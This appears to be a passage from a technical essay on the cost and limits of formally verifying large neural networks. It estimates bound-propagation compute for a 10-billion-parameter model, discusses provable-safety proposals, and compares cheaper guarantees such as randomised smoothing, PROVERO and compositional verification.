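If the hardware performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what a current data-centre GPU can reach in 16-bit arithmetic, one direction takes 10 seconds. Verifiers normally use 32-bit arithmetic, which is more than ten times slower on such a GPU, so a few minutes is more realistic, but one pass is still feasible.

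### Memory

The weights take 40 GB in 32-bit precision and one coefficient matrix takes 0.4 GB, so in principle the pass fits on one 80 GB card. Existing software needs much more memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured peak memory at roughly 15 to 30 times the size of the weights, which would mean 0.6 to 1.2 TB here. The multiple doubled between four and eight layers, so it could be higher still at 100 layers.

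Better software could probably remove much of this overhead. In their eight-layer test, 9.7 of the 16.7 GB was in use before bounding began. Dividing the weights among GPUs also works better on deep networks, where the weights account for nearly all the minimum memory. Their formula gives about 6 GB per GPU for this network when eight are used, but they tested only two.

The search also needs memory for each subproblem's adjustable slopes. Reported figures for a network with 1,536 neurons imply about 0.37 MB per subproblem. If that grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a network with a million neurons would need about 240 MB per subproblem, and the 40 GB left on the card would hold about 170 subproblems at a time.

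### A thousand tokens

Suppose the same weights now process 1,000 tokens, as in a language model, with attention layers that let every token influence the others. Each layer then has 10 million values to bound, and each bound needs a row of 10 million coefficients. There are 1,000 times as many rows, and each is 1,000 times as long, so the pass costs a million times as much, about 10²² operations per direction. (Attention's own products would add some tens of per cent.)

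At the assumed speed, 10²² operations take 116 days on one GPU, or about three hours on 1,000 GPUs if no time is lost to communication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the same amount of computation would train this network on roughly 170 billion tokens. Large developers can afford that much computation.

A complete coefficient matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries and take 400 TB. The verifier can process the rows in groups to avoid storing the whole matrix at once. A group of 1,000 rows takes 40 GB.

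Several changes to the query or the method reduce these numbers. One is to let only the last of the 1,000 tokens vary. In most language models, the values computed for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so everything computed for the other tokens is constant, and the cost falls back to 10¹⁶ operations. Most of the products in attention also become linear, because one of the two factors is fixed. If only the first token may vary, its changes can reach all 1,000 positions and the cost stays at 10²², although the effective input dimension is 10,000 in both cases.

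An input set with few dimensions also lets a forward pass represent each value compactly. For example, if the tokens can move together in only ten directions, each value can be written as a constant, ten coefficients and one interval that collects all the other errors. The verifier can also use intervals for most neurons and run backward passes only for a selected few.

| Calculation | Operations | Time at 10¹⁵ per second | Largest array besides the weights |
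|---|---|---|---|
| One input vector, every neuron | 10¹⁶ | 10 s | 0.4 GB |
| 1,000 tokens, every neuron | 10²² | 116 days | 400 TB |
| 1,000 tokens, only the last varies | 10¹⁶ | 10 s | 0.4 GB |
| 1,000 tokens, ten directions | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.2 s | 0.5 GB |
| 1,000 tokens, 1,000 selected neurons | 10¹⁶ | 10 s | 40 GB |
| 1,000 tokens, one margin only | 6 × 10¹³ | 0.06 s | 0.04 GB |

The last three rows all rely on intervals, which is why they are so fast and also why they may prove nothing.

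### Whether the bounds will be tight enough

These figures don't show whether the pass will succeed. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, interval arithmetic multiplies the radius by 100 at each layer. The bounds would overflow around the twentieth of the 100 layers, because the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 3 × 10³⁸.

CROWN loses precision only at unstable neurons, but its errors accumulate too. If each layer increases the ratio of computed to true range width by 1%, the computed ranges are 2.7 times their true width after 100 layers. At 10% per layer they are 14,000 times their true width, and at 50% they are 4 × 10¹⁷ times. The actual percentage depends on the training, ε and the number of unstable neurons, and nobody has measured it on a network of this size.

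A GPU 1,000 times faster would finish the pass in 10 milliseconds but return the same bounds. Whether verification succeeds depends on how wide those bounds are compared with the true margin.

### What a search budget buys

If the first pass fails, the verifier has to split the problem into subproblems. Suppose it keeps the hidden bounds from the first pass and does the equivalent of 50 backward passes per subproblem for one margin. Each subproblem then takes 10¹² operations, so one GPU handles about 1,000 subproblems per second for a single input vector. At that rate, one GPU can complete 18 levels of splitting in ten minutes or 25 in a day, and 1,000 GPUs can complete 43 in a year.

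The number of levels the query needs depends on how much of the error in the bound the search must remove. Suppose 1% of the neurons (10,000) are unstable and each contributes equally to that error. If removing 0.1% of the error is enough to complete the proof, the search needs ten levels and takes about two seconds. If it has to remove 1%, it needs 100 levels and about 10³⁰ subproblems, which would take 1,000 GPUs 80 million billion years. The required percentage is unknown until somebody runs the first pass and a few splits.

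A theorem from Troxell and colleagues also suggests that the input set matters more than the parameter count. They consider how many linear pieces it takes to approximate the margin over the whole box, to within a relative error τ. If the margin is smooth, the number is at most

(1 + √(2β/τ))ᵈ,

up to a constant that depends on the norm, where d is the input dimension and β measures how much the gradient can change across the box. With β/τ = ½ this is 2ᵈ, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about 10³⁰¹⁰ for 10,000. The number of parameters does not appear, although a larger network may have a larger β. This is only an upper limit, and real margins may need far fewer pieces.

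### Why published curves can't fill the gap

The estimate still lacks the growth rate of the search, which no published curve comes close to measuring at this size. The depth comparisons in the competition stop at six hidden layers, and its largest network has 138 million parameters. For language models, the nearest thing to a curve is two measurements by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in which an attention query in GPT-2's second layer took 22 seconds on the small model and 2,700 seconds on the medium one. A power law in the parameter count through those two points predicts about 350 years at 10 billion parameters, while an exponential predicts more than 10⁸⁰ years. Neither extrapolation can be trusted, partly because the medium model's test also used half the perturbation radius.

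Parameter count would be a poor horizontal axis even with more data. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons has more than a billion weights, and CROWN bounded it on a single GPU. Troxell and colleagues' constant networks show that size can be completely irrelevant. Each input x first passes through

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β),

which equals t for every x between α and β. If the ε-box lies inside that range, the rest of the network receives a single point, so all its neurons are stable. The 10-billion-parameter network could follow this layer, and one interval pass would settle the query in less than a second. Meanwhile, vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters still defeat the best verifiers on many queries.

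Even a very large network can be easy to verify if ε is tiny. If rounding is not a problem, interval arithmetic can prove robustness at some nonzero radius for any network with a positive margin at the reference input. A claim to have verified a very large model therefore means little without the radius. If researchers lower ε as their models grow, to keep the queries solvable, verification time will appear to grow much more slowly with model size than it would at a fixed ε.

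Certified training also slows the growth in the compute needed for verification, but large language models have not been trained this way, and there is no evidence that it would work on them without a serious loss of ability.

The choice of queries also distorts the curve. Some proposers filter out the easy queries. Nobody proposes a benchmark that no tool can load, so the largest networks are missing from the results instead of being recorded as failures.

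Extrapolating from past results is also unreliable because the algorithms and the tasks change from one result to the next. The ACAS Xu networks of 2017 had 13,305 parameters and were the subject of complete proofs about a collision-avoidance system. The one-layer network of 2026 had 80,000 times as many parameters, but it was used in a memory test of a single bounding pass. A line through these two points would reach 10 billion parameters in less than two years, even though they measure different tasks. Past progress is an equally poor guide to what is impossible, because a new method could reduce the number of levels in a way that no existing curve shows.

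### Proposals for provable safety

Some researchers want proofs about AI systems far more capable than any network verified so far. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to control such systems, since even a superintelligent one can't do what is provably impossible. In their plan, AI may write the programs and proofs, but a simple trusted program checks the proofs. They mention a proof checker for general mathematics written in only 300 lines of Python. Checking a proof is quick, even though finding it can take an exponential search.

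If a safety property holds for a neural network on a digital computer, a proof of it must exist, because a proof could list every possible combination of input values. But for a network with 10,000 inputs of 32 bits each, that list would have about 10^96,330 entries, and a proof is useful only if it is short enough to find.

They do not plan to run a verifier on a 10-billion-parameter network, however. They expect that most verified systems will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. A network would learn a task, and other AI tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated tool extracted an addition algorithm from a network as Python code. A proof in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, then showed that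 the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

The cost estimate above is therefore no objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, and it helps to explain why they prefer code. The plan depends on people or AI tools being able to extract the useful abilities of a large model. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of performance, since they think networks are special because of how they learn rather than how they run. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its research areas but calls it a form of capability reduction. Its example is a physicist who can program a rocket-steering algorithm but can't write down how they recognise their own mother. The speaker in another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software tools but thinks that using them in place of generally capable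 AI would be uncompetitive. The addition example does little to settle this disagreement, because people already knew how to program addition.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows that the AI system meets the specification within that model. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof that people can read and check. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a finite run comes with a known limit on what it has not covered. A sound neural network verifier would reach level 9, but only for the property in its query.

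They also suggest dividing a proof into smaller ones. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that two searches of size 2ⁿ take far less work than one of size 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about 2 million steps instead of a trillion. Programs suit this method because programmers already divide them into functions with separate purposes. A network's layers come without stated purposes, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier would have to infer what each part should guarantee.

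The block-by-block plan of Ladner and Althoff would do this for language models. If one block's output does not fit into the box assumed for the next, they suggest spending more time on tighter bounds, enlarging that box, or retraining the block. Tightening one block can also make later blocks easier to verify. Ladner and Althoff believe a combination of these steps could close the remaining gap for GPT-2. For the 100-layer example, the plan would replace one deep query with 100 shallow ones, each quick to bound. But a box does not record how its coordinates depend on one another, so every boundary adds some looseness, and an excess of 10% per boundary again makes the ranges 14,000 times too wide. Troxell and colleagues also suggest using separate verifiers for the components of language models to improve scalability.

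The hope that AI will take over proving seems more realistic. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to formalise their own proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. But those proofs are about their method, and better theorem proving would not by itself tighten the bounds on a large network. There may also be no short proof to find for a given network.

### What the proof would be about

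Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues against both proposals but barely mentions the cost of computing a proof. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with theorem proving, but objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers people worry about involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can model precisely.

One example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software engineers checked for coding errors with a formal tool. One analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Another example is a machine that provably never makes harmful DNA. Dickson argues that proving this would require simulating a virus's effects on a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Even with a correct proof, a buyer would need to know that the machine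 they received is the one the proof describes.

A reader commented that this example is an objection to a stronger claim than the article's targets made. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a synthesizer that can't make certain listed pathogens, which requires no simulation of the body. The commenter is right about the synthesizer, but that guarantee is narrower and would not cover a new virus, which is one of the cases Dickson has in mind.

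Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the difficulty. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a verifier would need either a detailed model of the advice's consequences or a reliable way to read what the system "believes" to be harmful. They hope AI can help write and criticise specifications, and note that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for one part. For example, a rule that a car must not hit anything is easier to state than a rule for correctly recognising every object. The Singapore report, however, describes sound models of the physical world as "challenging to construct".

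Reducing the compute a proof needs and choosing which property to prove are separate problems. A perfect definition of harm would not narrow the relaxation gap. Even if verification took no compute, a proof that a model's next token stays the same throughout an ε-box would not show whether the model gives dangerous advice. Ladner and colleagues report that since 2026, version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for writing properties, has allowed nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks, but users still have to express what they want as conditions on the networks' inputs and outputs.

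Engineers can often specify the property they want to prove about a controller with a few inputs, and the verifier may finish the proof. Specifying the property and finishing the proof are both open problems for a language model with billions of parameters. A verifier could become fast enough to prove robustness within a small box of inputs long before anyone can define "safe" for every conversation.

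## Guarantees that cost less on large models

Running a network takes far less computation than bounding its outputs. For the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter network, a forward pass on one input vector takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, so a CROWN pass in one direction takes as much computation as 500,000 forward passes. Several methods therefore run the network on random inputs instead, which gives a weaker guarantee. Another option keeps the full guarantee by splitting the network into parts that existing verifiers can handle.

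### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed version, g, and certifies g. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, runs f on each copy and returns the most common class.

Suppose f returns the correct class on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above ½. If an attacker moves x by a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves too, but it still overlaps the old one. The share falls most when the boundary between classes is a flat plane at right angles to the move. In that case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This is above ½ as long as r is less than

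R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, p = 0.99 gives R = 2.33σ. The formula doesn't involve the network's weights or layers, so it works for any architecture.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound computed from samples. If the network gives all n copies the same label and the certificate may be wrong with probability α, the bound is the p that solves pⁿ = α. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, this gives p = 0.99993 and R = 3.8σ, the largest radius that this many samples can certify. A million copies raise the limit only to 4.35σ. Certifying a much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the input harder to classify.

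For the 10-billion-parameter network, 100,000 forward passes take 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or two seconds at the speed assumed earlier. With 1,000 tokens per input, they take 33 minutes, compared with 116 days for a bounding pass in one direction. The time grows only in proportion to the parameter count.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the formula and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

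The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* that f can have a counterexample very close to x and still produce a good smoothed classifier, because smoothing depends on how common errors are around x. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which runs f many times for every prediction.

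The guarantee is also weak for the ε-boxes used in most verification queries. The corner of a box with d coordinates is ε√d from the centre, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers the box only up to ε = R/√d. ImageNet classifiers commonly take 150,528 input values, which makes √d about 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers only a third of a brightness step per pixel. Covering 8/255 would take a radius of 12.2 and, with 100,000 samples, a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range of a pixel. R alone can't guarantee a larger ε, because a flat boundary perpendicular to the box's diagonal can make g change class at exactly R/√d.

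### Estimating how often a property fails

PROVERO, built by Baluta and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and uses random samples to test what share of the input set violates the property. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if the true share is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. Between these values, it may return either answer. The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of samples, while the share itself depends on the distribution they are drawn from, which is usually uniform.

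PROVERO can return "yes" even when counterexamples exist. In the hand-worked network at ε = 1.51, they fill only about 0.002% of the box. With θ = 0.1% and δ = 1%, PROVERO would return "yes" at least 99% of the time, but an attacker could still directly choose an input from the corner that contains the counterexamples.

Estimating the share directly takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or 55 million for η = 0.1% and δ = 1%. Baluta and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 1,083 GPU hours on a 152-layer image classifier. PROVERO saves samples by testing easier claims first. If the threshold is 10% and the true share is 30%, it needs 4,246 samples to show that the share is well above the threshold. It needs the most samples when the share is close to the threshold.

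The largest networks tested with PROVERO were five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. VGG-16, for example, has 15 million hidden units (neurons) and 138 million parameters. With θ and η both at 0.1%, PROVERO needed about 658,000 samples per image for VGG-16, which takes 33 minutes at the reported average of 3 milliseconds per sample. It reached a verdict on more than 98% of the ImageNet queries. ERAN, a verifier that computes worst-case bounds, timed out on all five networks.

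Baluta and colleagues also measured the largest radius at which PROVERO still certified that fewer than about 0.1% of inputs were adversarial. Across images, this radius had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded. The certified radius is therefore useful for comparing the robustness of images or networks, but despite the high correlation, it isn't a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterexample.

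### Conformal bounds

Conformal methods use a set of calibration samples to predict a range for the next one. Suppose the smallest margin among 999 random inputs from the box is 0.3. The margin of a further random input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so the probability that it is below 0.3 is at most 1 in 1,000.

That probability is over the random draw of both the 999 calibration inputs and the new input. The stronger claim, that at least 99.9% of the box lies above the bound for the particular 999 inputs drawn, has a confidence of only 1 − 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 63%. Raising that confidence to 99% takes 4,603 calibration inputs.

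As with PROVERO, the number of samples does not depend on the size of the network. The guarantee applies only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, and an attacker may choose inputs from a different one.

### Tightening bounds by sampling

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines sampling with bound propagation in a method called PT-LiRPA. PT-LiRPA runs random inputs through the network, records the lowest and highest value entering each neuron, and uses these narrower ranges in CROWN's linear bounds. On a small example with a true minimum output of −33, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −56, CROWN gives −42 and PT-LiRPA gives −34.4.

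They offer two guarantees. In the weaker one, the final bound holds on at least a share R of the box with confidence ψ. (This R is a share, not a radius.) For a network with m neurons, each neuron needs

ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

samples of its own. With ψ = 99% and R = 99.9%, that is about 11.5 million per neuron for 1,000 neurons, or 11.5 billion in total. For a million neurons the total is about 2 × 10¹⁶. Marzari and colleagues call the overhead negligible, which is hard to reconcile with this formula for large networks. Even their small example, with four hidden neurons, would need about 24,000 samples per neuron by the formula, but it uses 10,000.

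Missing 0.1% of the box can matter a lot in high dimensions. If a first-layer neuron adds up 784 inputs, each of which can move by ε, its value can change by 784ε in either direction. But the largest change among 10,000 random samples will typically be about 62ε, because random changes mostly cancel. If the neuron's value at the centre is 100ε, sampling makes it look stable although it is not. A verifier can easily compute the exact range in the first layer, but not in deeper layers, where sampling has the same problem.

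The stronger guarantee covers every input in the box. It extends each end of a sampled range by an allowance, which depends on the gap between the two most extreme samples at that end and on an assumption about how quickly values become rarer near the true limit. If each end has probability p of being wrong, the ranges for all m neurons are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 1,000 neurons and 99% confidence, p has to be 5 × 10⁻⁶. In the simplest case, where a neuron's values are evenly spread, the allowance is about 200,000 times the gap. Reducing the allowance to a tenth of the neuron's range takes about 2 million samples per neuron.

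In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR networks, the method certified radii up to 3.31 times as large as those from earlier probabilistic methods and up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers. Some of the gain over worst-case verifiers may come from the method's weaker guarantee rather than from a smaller relaxation gap.

### Proving a network in parts

The assume-guarantee reasoning proposed for language models also works on ordinary networks. If the network is split into two parts, a verifier proves that the first part's output always lies in some set I and that the second part satisfies the property for every input in I. The combined guarantee is not probabilistic. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies the main difficulty as finding suitable assumptions, which here means finding I.

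*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that automates this search. CoVeNN checks each part with an existing verifier and describes the values at the cut with one interval per neuron. If the first intervals are too wide, it uses gradient descent to search for extreme outputs, proposes intervals between the observed and the proved ranges, and tries to prove those.

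Even when the verifier can't prove a proposed limit, the attempt can tighten the existing one. Suppose the proved lower limit for a neuron is −5, the lowest value found is −2 and CoVeNN proposes −3. If the verifier can show only that the value is never more than 1 below −3, then −4 is a valid limit.

The tests covered seven image networks, with 20 robustness properties each. They ran on a 24 GB GPU, with an hour per property. The table shows how many properties each method proved. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it.

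| Network | Layers | Parameters | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, first intervals only | CoVeNN with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 230,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 348,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 706,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
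| Total | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

The CoVeNN columns use NeuralSAT for the individual parts. α,β-CROWN alone proved 11 properties, and CoVeNN proved 59 when it used α,β-CROWN instead.

Most of NeuralSAT's zeros occurred because it ran out of memory, so the results mainly show that CoVeNN avoids this problem. On ResNet6, which fitted on the GPU whole, CoVeNN did not split the network and proved the same 11 properties as NeuralSAT. The largest network has just over a million neurons, about as many as the 10-billion-parameter example, but only 1/14,000 as many parameters.

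The intervals at each cut lose information, and refinement can recover only some of it. In the hand-worked network at ε = 1.4, a cut after the ReLUs gives 0 ≤ a ≤ 4.8 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.8. These intervals are exact, so refinement can't narrow them. But they allow a = 4.8 and b = 0.8 together, which no input produces, and the second part again gives y ≥ −5.6. CROWN proves the property easily without a cut. With the cut, the proof would need an assumption that links the two neurons, such as a + b ≤ 4.8.

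Every cut can add looseness of this kind, so CoVeNN's rules for choosing cuts favour a few large parts, and it used only three for the 110-layer network. CoVeNN also cannot refute a property, because a violation in the second part may start from values that the first part never produces.

### Splitting the system instead

The same reasoning can leave the network out of the proof. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an autonomous system without its vision network and computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. For a taxiing aircraft, such an assumption might be that the network never badly misjudges the aircraft's position twice in a row. The analysis doesn't use the network's weights, so the computation it requires does not grow with their number.

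The proof holds only if that assumption is true. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest checking it with a monitor while the system runs, but the system then needs a safe response when the check fails. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which engineers derive a specification for the network from the system's safety property. A neural network verifier has to prove that the network meets this specification, and a general theorem prover proves the rest. This removes the need for a monitor but brings back the computation needed to verify the network.

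### Choosing a weaker guarantee

| Method | Growth of cost with model size | What the result establishes | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | proportional to one forward pass | g keeps its answer within an ℓ2 radius, with a small chance of error | ImageNet classifier with a diffusion model |
| PROVERO | proportional to one forward pass | violations fill at most a share θ + η of the set, with confidence 1 − δ | DenseNet-121, 50 million hidden units |
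| PT-LiRPA, weaker guarantee | forward passes that grow slightly faster than m² | the bound holds on a share R of the box, with confidence ψ | MNIST, CIFAR and competition networks |
| CoVeNN | depends on the parts, with memory set by the largest | full proof, if the intervals at the cuts are tight enough | ResNet36, 706,000 parameters |

If the perturbations are random, as with sensor noise, the share of failures may be what an engineer needs to know, provided the samples come from a realistic noise distribution. Against an attacker, randomised smoothing is the strongest of the options that scale to large models, as long as an ℓ2 radius describes the threat and there is enough compute for the extra forward passes. If verifying a controller or a medium-sized network runs out of GPU memory, splitting the proof is worth trying before accepting a probability of failure.
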